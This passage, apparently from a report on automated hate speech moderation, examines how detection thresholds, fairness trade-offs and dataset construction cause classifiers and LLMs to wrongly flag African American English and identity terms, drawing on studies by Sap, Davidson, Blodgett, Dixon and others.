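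Raising the threshold does not always improve precision as much as it does in the table. Tonneau and colleagues found that precision stayed low even among the highest-scoring tweets. On average, 38% of the top 0.5% were offensive but not hateful, meaning they used profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group. A higher threshold does little to protect harmless posts to which the model gives scores as high as those of real hate speech.

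### One threshold, two dialects

Suppose 100 million of the billion posts are in one dialect, with the same prevalence and recall as elsewhere but a false positive rate of 0.02% instead of 0.01%. The classifier correctly removes 16,000 of the dialect's 20,000 hateful posts and wrongly removes about 20,000 harmless ones, so precision is about 44%. Someone who writes 1,000 harmless posts a year in the dialect can expect to have one wrongly removed every five years, compared with one every ten years for other users.

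The dialect accounts for 10% of posts and 18% of wrongful removals, yet the platform's overall precision falls only from 62% to 59%. A company could therefore publish an accurate overall figure and still have a gap this large.

A platform can wrongly remove more posts in one dialect even if it applies the same threshold to everyone. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a "score shift", in which a model consistently gives one group's posts higher scores. If the shift is large enough, a threshold that is ideal for everyone else produces false positives in that group. The Jigsaw team studied comments that mention identities such as "gay" or "Muslim", but the same reasoning applies to dialects. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a toxicity model had a higher false positive rate for African American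 English at every threshold except the extremes.

A slight upward shift in a model's scores for a dialect can double wrongful removals in that dialect. Suppose a model's totals for harmless posts, before it converts them to scores, follow a bell curve. A threshold that catches 0.01% of these posts is 3.72 standard deviations above their average. If the curve for harmless posts in the dialect is 0.18 standard deviations higher, the same threshold catches 0.02% of them. The two curves overlap by about 93%, so most harmless posts in the dialect would score much like harmless posts elsewhere. If the totals for hateful posts in the dialect also followed a bell curve of that width and shifted upwards by the same amount, recall in the dialect would rise to about 85%, but precision would still be only 46%.

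A small shift like this is easy to overlook. One measure that Borkan and colleagues propose is the probability that a random hateful post from outside the group scores higher than a random harmless post from within it. A low value suggests false positives at many thresholds. In the bell-curve example, shifting only the harmless posts lowers the measure from 0.9994 to 0.9990 but doubles wrongful removals. The measure barely changes because it averages over the whole curve, whereas a threshold for automatic removal is far out at one end. An auditor who wants to estimate wrongful removals therefore needs each group's error rates at the threshold the platform uses.

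In the same example, raising the threshold only for posts in the dialect would bring their false positive rate back to 0.01%, but it would also cut recall for those posts from 80% to about 75%. The platform would also need to identify the dialect reliably. A better solution would be a model that distinguishes friendly from hostile uses in the dialect as well as it does elsewhere.

### When prevalence differs between groups

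A further constraint applies if one group's posts really are hateful more often than another's. It became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups.

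Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the disparity ProPublica found was a direct consequence of the equal precision that Northpointe defended. Rearranging the precision formula gives:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × r

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose prevalence is 0.02% in the first group and 0.04% in the second, and both have a precision of 62% and a recall of 80%. The false positive rate is then 0.01% in the first and 0.02% in the second. If the platform instead equalises the false positive rates at 0.01% and keeps recall at 80%, precision is 62% in the first and 76% in the second. Using a separate threshold for each group can change which measure differs, but it cannot equalise precision, recall and the false positive rate all at once.

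Equalising two of the measures across groups can mean missing many true cases. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Giving both groups the same false positive rate while keeping precision at 59% would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ may be preferable in some cases.

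Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. Their first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the posts scoring 0.3 are hateful in either group. The other two are that hateful posts have the same average score in both groups, and that harmless posts do too. All three conditions can hold only if both groups have the same proportion of hateful posts or the model predicts perfectly.

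If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals p, the share of its posts that are hateful. Let x be the average score of its hateful posts and y that of its harmless ones. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if both sides are zero, which means every hateful post scores 1 and every harmless post scores 0.

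### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem shows that a particular gap is unavoidable. In the invented dialect case, prevalence is the same in both groups, so it is mathematically possible for a platform to equalise all the error rates. When prevalence does differ, the formula limits how much of the gap that difference can explain. If one group's prevalence is twice another's and its false positive rate is five times as high, the difference in prevalence would account for only a factor of two with equal precision and recall.

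Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending a way to resolve the conflict or judging any particular application. Their result applies equally to scores from human decision-makers, so replacing the classifier with moderators would not avoid the conflict.

Later work has looked for ways to reduce the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites a proof that calibrated scores can be compatible with equal error rates if a system enforces the two at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that equal precision and equal error rates can coexist when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) shows that many models can equalise precision and both error rates to within a small margin, despite a moderate difference in prevalence.

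That last result is encouraging, but the size of the margin matters a great deal for hate speech. A difference of one percentage point in false positive rates might be tolerable in a courtroom, but on the invented platform it would be 100 times the entire false positive rate and would mean about ten million more wrongful removals per billion posts. Comparing rates as ratios makes more sense for events this rare.

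The theorems also assume that the labels are right. Chouldechova warns that COMPAS data record who was caught, not everyone who reoffended, and that the findings may mislead if police catch one group more often. Annotators can cause a similar problem. Suppose they mistakenly label half of the dialect's 20,000 wrongful removals as hateful. The measured prevalence of hate speech in the dialect rises to 0.03%, so its speakers appear to post more of it than other people. The dialect's false positive rate appears to be the normal 0.01%, and its precision appears to be 72%, better than everyone else's.

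A gap in false positive rates between groups doesn't prove that a model is biased. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that these rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so a gap can be hard to interpret. For example, if the dialect's speakers also posted another 100 million bland greetings that the classifier never flagged, their false positive rate would fall from 0.02% to 0.01%, but they would still lose the same 20,000 posts.

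### What each mistake should cost

Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule by comparing expected costs. If a post has a probability q of being hateful, removing it has an expected cost of (1 − q) times the cost of a wrongful removal, and leaving it up has an expected cost of q times the cost of a missed violation. Assuming that correct decisions cost nothing, the platform should remove the post when q exceeds this threshold, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) sets out explicitly:

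cost of wrongful removal / (cost of wrongful removal + cost of missed violation)

If a wrongful removal and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. If a missed violation is five times as bad, it is about 17%, and the platform should remove many posts that are probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. The formula requires a calibrated probability, and a raw score may not be one.

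Of the three thresholds in the table, the high one is best if a missed violation is less than twice as bad as a wrongful removal, the middle one if it is between 2 and 20 times as bad, and the low one if it is more than 20 times as bad.

Dialect bias can undermine a platform's choice of threshold, however the platform weighs wrongful removals against missed hate speech. Suppose it considers the two errors equally bad and intends to remove only posts that are more likely hateful than not. If precision in a dialect is 44%, then 56% of the posts it removes in that dialect are harmless. The platform is holding the dialect's speakers to a stricter standard than it intended, probably without knowing it.

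In a January 2025 video, transcribed by Hendrix (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*, Meta's chief executive argued that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts affects millions of people. Zuckerberg said that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything. He called this a trade-off and acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff". A wrongful removal also penalises someone who broke no rule, whereas users can still report a hateful post that the filter missed.

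Some evidence suggests that users share this preference. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, surveyed 160 regular social media users about a fictional platform's decisions on 40 tweets, half of them hateful. Some participants could answer with any number, so they could give a decision twice the number if they found it twice as objectionable. Their answers gave the ratios that a formula needs to weight the two kinds of error. Participants objected more when the platform moderated harmless posts than when it missed hateful ones. But the survey measured disagreement with decisions about isolated tweets, which may not reflect how much repeated abuse harms the people it targets.

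The case for favouring protection starts with the harm that missed hate speech can do to the people it targets. Tonneau and colleagues cite research linking exposure to online hate with worse mental health and with violence, including attacks on refugees in Germany and the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. Missed hate speech can also reduce free expression. The campaign group Index on Censorship agreed that Meta's filters had too often removed legal speech, but warned that scaling them back could let in harassment that drives people to silence themselves or leave. Counting only removed posts as lost speech therefore understates how much speech a high threshold can suppress. The same filter may remove a minority group's friendly posts and leave up abuse of its members.

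The harm from a mistake also varies from post to post. In Elkan's banking example, approving a fraudulent payment costs more as the sum grows, while refusing a legitimate one causes about the same annoyance whatever its size, so the bank should be more suspicious of large payments. It is harder to decide how suspicious to be of popular posts, because a large audience increases both the harm of leaving up an attack and the loss from removing a legitimate argument.

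The threshold can also depend on the penalty. Suppose showing a post to fewer people prevents nearly as much harm as removing it, but does only a quarter of the damage if the post is harmless. If wrongful removals and missed violations are equally bad, the threshold would be 50% for removal but about 20% for reduced reach. Tonneau and colleagues favour measures like reduced reach, together with human review of the posts that models rank highest. They argue that automation alone leaves more hate speech online and removes more legitimate speech.

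## Laboratory studies of African American English

In 2019 two research teams reported that hate speech models flagged tweets in African American English (AAE) much more often than other tweets. Later papers still cite their figures, especially an error rate of 46% on AAE tweets. The models were trained on public datasets and are now several generations old. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how a dialect gap arises, but weaker evidence about how many posts a platform wrongly removes today.

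### Estimating a tweet's dialect

Both teams had to sort millions of tweets by dialect, too many for people to read, so they used an estimator that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, had built from tweets that carried the sender's location. Blodgett and colleagues matched 90 million messages, from an archive of 16 billion sent in 2013, to US census block groups, areas that typically have 600 to 3,000 residents. After dropping retweets, links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, they had 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. For each user, they averaged the racial make-up of the places the person had tweeted from.

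The model learns four vocabularies, one for each of four census groups (non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian), and assigns every word in a tweet to one of them. The probability that a word belongs to vocabulary k is proportional to:

(how common the word is in vocabulary k) × (nₖ + 10πₖ) / (n + 10)

Here n is the number of other words in the tweet, nₖ is how many of those are currently assigned to vocabulary k, and πₖ is group k's share of the population where the user tweets. The 10 sets how much weight the neighbourhood's population gets. Suppose someone in an area that is 30% Black and 70% white writes a tweet in which four of the five other words are assigned to the Black vocabulary and the fifth to the white one. The second factor is then 7/15 for the Black vocabulary and 8/15 for the white one. A word that is equally common in both has a 47% chance of being assigned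 to the Black vocabulary, and a word ten times as common in the Black vocabulary has a 90% chance. The software repeats these assignments over the whole collection and revises the vocabularies as it goes. A tweet's AAE score is roughly the share of its words that end up in the Black vocabulary.

Blodgett and colleagues checked their result against features of AAE that linguists had already documented. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in the Black vocabulary as outside it. "Iont", for "I don't", was about 930 times as common. The exception was "brotha", which seems to have passed into general use. Constructions such as "I be tripping" were about 12 times as common in tweets by users with high scores as in white-aligned tweets.

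The estimator evidently detects the dialect, but it doesn't show the race of the person tweeting. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures a rough proxy, noting that many African Americans do not speak AAE and some AAE speakers are not African American. The words most typical of the Black vocabulary also included disguised swearwords such as "bxtch" and "axx". If swearing raises a tweet's AAE score, a model that flags swearing will flag more tweets scored as AAE for that reason alone.

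### The 46% error rate

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech models. Thomas Davidson and others published the smaller collection in 2017, after searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech. At least three crowdworkers labelled each of its 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. Antigoni Founta and others published the larger collection in 2018. Five workers labelled each of its roughly 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

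Tweets with high AAE scores were more likely to be labeled "offensive" in the Davidson data (correlation 0.42) and "abusive" in the Founta data (0.35). The correlations with the hate labels were far weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14 respectively.

Sap and colleagues then trained a recurrent neural network on part of each dataset and tested it on tweets left out of training. Transformers have since largely replaced this type of model, which reads text in sequence. The table gives the false positive rate for each label, the share of tweets without that label to which the model wrongly gave it.

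| Training data | Label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The widely cited 46% is therefore an error rate for offensive language, which the Davidson data treats as separate from hate speech. For hate speech itself, one model wrongly flagged AAE tweets more often than other tweets, and the other did so less often. About a quarter of the tweets without the "offensive" label in the Davidson data were labeled "hate speech", so part of the 46% may be hate speech that the model put in the milder class. The sample is also small, since Sap and colleagues' proportions imply that the test portion had only about 840 tweets without the "offensive" label across all dialects. Davidson and others found the tweets by searching for hate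 terms, so the rate cannot be applied to ordinary posts.

The true rate could also be higher, because the table omits errors where the crowdworkers and the model both mislabeled a friendly AAE tweet.

The model trained on the Davidson data also missed a larger share of the white-aligned tweets that the workers had labelled offensive or hateful. It classified 7.9% of them as neither, compared with 1.1% of such tweets in AAE.

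Sap and colleagues trained both models themselves. A news item from the University of Washington's Allen School, where several members of the team worked, repeated the 46% figure but attributed the errors to a tool that Twitter used.

The team ran the models on Blodgett and colleagues' collection of more ordinary tweets. Those tweets were unlabelled, so the comparison assumes that tweets in each dialect are equally toxic on average. The model trained on the Davidson data gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The other model's average probabilities for "abusive" were 24.6% and 11.4%. The common statement that classifiers flag AAE up to twice as often comes from these results.

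The estimator had only guessed the dialect from words and geography. Sap and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by using 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. The average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for tweets by Black participants and 13.5% for those by white participants, a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio should be smaller here than in the first comparison, which used only tweets with an AAE score above 80%, because many Black people write little or no AAE on Twitter. The survey included only 374 Black participants, but the gap clearly does not depend on the estimator alone.

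### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues suspected that the crowdworkers were misreading AAE, and tested this by showing 1,351 tweets to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race. When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, the first group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, the second 33.1% and the third 30.1%. With "maybe" counted as half a yes, the average was 0.55 in the first group and 0.44 in the other two. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, only information about race made a significant difference, with an average of 0.25 compared with 0.33 for text alone.

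The extra information clearly changed the labels, but the instructions for both informed groups also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave the N-word ending in "-a" and the suffix "-ass" as examples. Some workers may have followed this hint. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and no panel of AAE speakers judged which labels were right.

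### Five datasets and two words

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested a wider range of training data, using five datasets. Davidson had helped to build one of them. Two others came from Zeerak Waseem, one of them with Dirk Hovy, and used labels for racism and sexism. Jennifer Golbeck and others had labelled the fourth for harassment, and the fifth was the Founta dataset. The team trained a logistic regression on each dataset, a simple model that adds up weights for the words and short phrases in a tweet.

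They then compared how often each model flagged tweets in two sets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection. One set had 1.1 million tweets by users whose language scored at least 80% on the Black vocabulary ("Black-aligned"), and the other had 14.5 million by users who scored at least 80% on the white vocabulary ("white-aligned"). The team drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each set, with replacement, and recorded the share of each sample that the model put in each class. This method, called bootstrap sampling, shows how much a result varies by chance. The ratios below are the average share for Black-aligned tweets divided by the average share for white-aligned tweets. The last two columns give results from the same test limited to tweets that contain a particular word.

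| Training data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio | Ratio with the N-word ending in "-a" | Ratio with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
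| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

All five models flagged Black-aligned tweets more often than White-aligned tweets for at least one kind of abuse, and the model trained on Davidson's own data had the widest gap. Unlike the error rates in the previous experiment, these gaps include hate speech. But the models' hate speech predictions were unreliable overall. When Davidson and colleagues tested each model on held-out tweets from the dataset it was trained on, only about a third of the tweets that the Davidson and Founta models classified as hate speech were labeled that way in the data.

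Black-aligned tweets contain more of the words that the models look for, which could explain the gap in flags. The columns for single words therefore compare only tweets that contain the same word. The N-word ending in "-a" appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets that contained it, the gap in hate speech flags disappeared or slightly reversed. The Founta model classified 91% of the Black-aligned ones and 93% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech.

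Equal treatment of the word is still a concern. Davidson and colleagues expected a well-functioning model to flag the white-aligned tweets more often, since African Americans typically use this form of the word innocuously. A model that flags nearly every use treats both groups alike, but most of the people whose tweets it wrongly flags will be those who use the word as a friendly term of address.

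The published rates can also be used to estimate how much this one word contributed. The Founta model flags 11.1% of Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, and tweets containing the word account for about 2.1 of those percentage points (2.25% × 91%). On white-aligned tweets, they account for only 0.1 of 6.1 points. The word therefore explains nearly two-fifths of the five-point gap, and its share is about the same in the Davidson model. Without those tweets, the ratio would fall from 1.8 to about 1.6 in the Founta model and from 2.6 to about 2.0 in the Davidson model, so most of the gap must come from something else. Other listed words probably explain some of it. Davidson and colleagues suspect that harmless features of the dialect also contribute, but they did not examine which words drove the predictions.

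A higher rate of real abuse in Black-aligned tweets is unlikely to explain the whole gap in flagging rates, although "Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets" acknowledges that such a difference might exist. The model trained on the Founta dataset flagged 17.8% of Black-aligned tweets as abusive and 8.0% of white-aligned ones. Founta and others had estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the category, so most of the model's flags were probably wrong for both groups. For real abuse to explain the whole gap, its rate would have to be nearly ten percentage points higher in Black-aligned tweets, more than three times the top of that range.

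### How a model learns the shortcut

The bias begins when researchers collect the data. Hate speech is rare, so a random sample would contain little of it, and researchers search for suspicious words instead. The Davidson data came from a search of Twitter for terms in the Hatebase dictionary. Some of the terms that AAE speakers use were much more common on Twitter than the others, so AAE was over-represented in the data. The search also returned harmless tweets, because Hatebase lists "bird", "charlie" and "yankees".

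*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that models may learn and amplify a false link between AAE and abuse even from perfectly labelled data, and proposes a training method to reduce the problem. Collecting tweets through a search can create such a link. Suppose a search returns 1,000 tweets, 200 of them in AAE. Of these 200, 150 are offensive, so the odds are 3 to 1. The other 800 include many about baseball, and only 400 are offensive, so the odds are 1 to 1. In this sample, an AAE spelling such as "iont" triples the odds that a tweet is offensive compared with the non-AAE tweets, although it may not raise the odds on Twitter as a whole.

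Annotators can then strengthen the link. They usually see a tweet without its author, its audience or the conversation around it, and may not know the dialect. Davidson and colleagues report that 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta data were in Venezuela. If annotators in the invented example misread 30 of the 50 harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the odds that an AAE tweet is labelled offensive rise from 3:1 to 9:1.

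Hate-speech classifiers are most likely to make mistakes with words that are slurs in one setting and ordinary in another, including slurs that LGBTQ people have reclaimed. In African American English, "his ass" can simply mean "him". Sap and colleagues found that Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%.

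Finally, training gives a positive weight to a dialect marker that helps the model reproduce the labels. A simple model trained on the invented sample would raise a doubtful tweet's score from 0.5 to 0.75 if the tweet contained "iont", or to 0.9 if the sample included the mislabelled tweets. When Sap and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the Founta data, the singular and plural of the N-word ending in "-a" had the largest weights for "hateful". When they separately removed the tweets containing either form, the correlation between AAE and "hateful" dropped from 0.14 to 0.05. The correlation between AAE and "abusive" did not depend on any single word.

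*How AI Fails* instead argues that AAE is rare in training data and that models come to associate unusual language with toxicity. That may be true of some models, but it does not fit the Davidson data, which had too much AAE and produced the widest gap. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, note that English has more training data than any other language, so a shortage of data is only part of the reason models misread a dialect of English. They argue that the datasets teach models to judge a message by its vocabulary and not by what it does, such as threatening someone or greeting a friend. Two of the three work for a company, Tuteliq, and their argument is partly a proposal for how to build and test safety systems, but it matches the evidence on AAE well.

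### Who labels what as toxic

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined whether annotators' ratings vary with their beliefs. In the first experiment, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE without swearing, and five contained swearing but no slurs. The second experiment imitated ordinary data collection: 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post.

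People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in those ratings. They were also slightly more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist, with a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Sabadin and colleagues cite both results together without mentioning the difference in size. Annotators' beliefs appear to matter much more for missed hate speech against Black people than for AAE posts being wrongly rated as racist, at least when the posts contain no swearing.

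The effect on AAE was clearer in the second experiment, where posts could include swearing and reclaimed slurs. Conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did, and the difference in racism ratings was larger for posts with the N-word ending in "-a".

Contrary to the team's expectations, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. Recruiting more Black annotators might therefore not be enough to correct the labels. However, the five AAE posts in the first experiment were mild (one joked about spending imaginary money on a home studio), and Black participants were only 13% of the sample. Familiarity with the dialect may also matter more than race, but neither experiment measured whether participants spoke AAE. Recruiting annotators who are alert to discrimination may not be enough either.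 Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled Waseem's dataset, and a model trained on it still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist at twice the rate of white-aligned ones.

In what it calls a pilot, the team also compared the 571 posts' ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17), although the difference just missed statistical significance.

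### Transformers and language models

The gap extends beyond the models of 2019. *How AI Fails* tested toxic-bert, a public transformer trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition, on 10,000 AAE and 10,000 white-aligned tweets. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the white-aligned ones. The average scores for identity hate, which is closer to hate speech, were 0.046 and 0.005, a ratio of nearly nine. These tweets also came from Blodgett and colleagues' collection, and Ghimire, who ran the test, treated all of them as harmless. Some were not, so part of the gap may reflect real differences in toxicity. Toxic-bert's developers now recommend a newer model, which Ghimire did not test.

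In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende (2024) compared six toxicity and sentiment tools on text from Twitter, YouTube and two sets of spoken interviews. Most of the tools scored African American English expressions worse, even after statistical adjustment for differences in content, with controls for grammar, word categories and meaning.

Studies of LLMs have mostly compared two versions of the same text, which avoids having to estimate anyone's dialect. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages expressing frustration or confrontation in standard English, and made an AAE version of each by applying nine grammatical features, such as "ain't" and habitual "be". Between January and March 2026, 19 LLMs, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4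 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, classified each message as toxic or not. Eighteen of the 19 labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 labelled the AAE versions angry more often, by an average of 15 points, though the difference was statistically significant for only nine.

This is the best evidence that grammar alone can make a difference, because the two versions mean the same thing. But the test used only 20 messages, all of them tense, and friendly greetings might show a smaller gap, or none. Törnberg also asked about toxicity in general and did not give the models a platform's hate speech rule. Such a rule might have led them to ignore tone.

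*Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tested hate-speech classification specifically. It used an LLM to rewrite 3,000 sentences from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan in five dialects, and counted how often the classification changed.

| Model | AAE | British | Indian | Jamaican | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.4% | 12.6% | 14.1% | 12.1% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.1% | 12.6% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 12.0% |
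| GPT-3.5-turbo | 20.0% | 20.6% | 20.9% | 22.6% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 8.5% | 10.5% | 10.7% | 7.7% | 10.5% |

The larger and newer models changed their verdicts less often, and in three of the four, rewriting sentences in AAE changed verdicts no more often than rewriting them in British English. Most models often switched from "hateful" to "not hateful" when a hateful sentence was rewritten in dialect, and so missed hate speech. When the original was harmless, the AAE and Jamaican versions were more likely than the others to be labelled "hateful", although GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B rarely made this mistake.

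The rewritten sentences are a serious weakness. One original sentence was "I would put it back in after the procedure". The AAE version opens "Ah'ma put it back in, fo sho, after dat procedure" and adds that the speaker has no time for mess. Llama-3-8B classified this version as hateful. For another 372 of the 15,000 texts, the LLM returned an apology instead of a rewrite. If the team left those in, they would account for about 2.5 percentage points of the average rate in the table, since an apology is not hateful. The study shows that the verdicts change easily, but it gives only a rough idea of how LLMs classify what AAE speakers actually write. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reached the same broad conclusions in the published version.

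LLMs can also pass the bias on to smaller models. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers put AAE tweets in the negative classes more often than standard English tweets and had a higher false positive rate for AAE. This matters to any company that uses an LLM to label training data for a cheaper filter. Telling the LLM which dialect a tweet was in made it flag AAE more often, the opposite of the effect on human annotators, so a platform can't assume that a note about dialect in the instructions will help.

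One source of the problem may be the stage of training in which developers teach an LLM to give answers that people prefer. They use a reward model, which scores candidate answers in place of a human judge. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on African American Language, the paper's term for AAE, than on mainstream English, and often gave text in the dialect lower scores. However, nobody in these studies has traced a wrong verdict on a post to a reward model.

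### From research models to a platform's filter

None of these experiments tested a large social platform's filter. Davidson and colleagues warn that classifiers trained on the five datasets would discriminate if a platform used them, but do not suggest that any platform does. A company has far more data than these teams had, and its reviewers apply a written rule instead of their own idea of what is offensive. That could make its labels better, though reviewers who don't know AAE may make the same mistakes as crowdworkers.

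Perspective, which Sap and colleagues tested in December 2018, was the closest thing to a live system in the 2019 experiments. Its toxicity scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45 on the two labelled datasets. On random samples from the two larger collections, the correlation was only 0.06 with AAE and 0.04 with being Black. Datasets full of listed words evidently exaggerate how strongly dialect and toxicity scores are related in everyday use. Even when the correlation is weak, there can still be a large gap among the highest-scoring posts.

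The research models also flagged far more tweets than a platform would. The 2019 classifiers put each tweet in its most likely class, and the Founta model classified more than one in ten Black-aligned tweets as hate speech. At a platform's higher threshold for automatic removal, the ratio between dialects could be smaller if most of the wrongly flagged AAE tweets have middling scores, or larger if the whole curve of scores is shifted, as in the earlier bell-curve example.

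Törnberg argues that the standard test, which checks a model against a small sample of human labels, is unlikely to reveal dialect bias, and that dialect rarely appears in the justifications LLMs generate for their verdicts. A company could test for the bias more directly by running matched pairs of posts through its own filter.

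## Tests of reclaimed slurs, identity terms and accounts of racism

Matched pairs can also isolate triggers other than dialect. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) reported in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. Only one word differs, so that word must be responsible. Researchers have used variations of this method to test which harmless posts a model flags and whether newer models still flag them.

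### Neutral sentences that name a group

Jigsaw's early models overrated the toxicity of some harmless sentences containing identity terms, the words people use for groups. Fortune (2017) reported that the company's tools rated "I am a gay black woman" as toxic but gave "I am a man" a very low score. In slides by Jigsaw, a model with no correction for bias gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82 and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" a score of 0.46.

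*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The last column of the table below gives the same estimate for other words.

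| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of its uses that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A model that learned only how often each word occurs in toxic comments would give "I am a gay man" a high score, because "gay" is common in such comments. Dixon and colleagues' model could take context into account, but its training data contained too few harmless uses of "gay" for it to learn to distinguish them from toxic ones.

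To test this explanation, the team filled templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]" with different identity terms, producing 77,000 phrases, half of them toxic. They then retrained the model with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to supply harmless uses of the worst-affected words. The variation in false positive rates between identity terms fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages increased it by 5%, so the reduction came from the choice of passages, not the amount of text. The retrained model ranked ordinary comments almost exactly as well as before, but most of the variation between identity terms remained.

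That model was a convolutional network, an older design without self-attention, but transformers can make the same mistake. *SS-BERT* (2021) cites research showing that BERT, a widely used transformer, gave too much weight to identity terms and too little to their context, which contributed to false positives.

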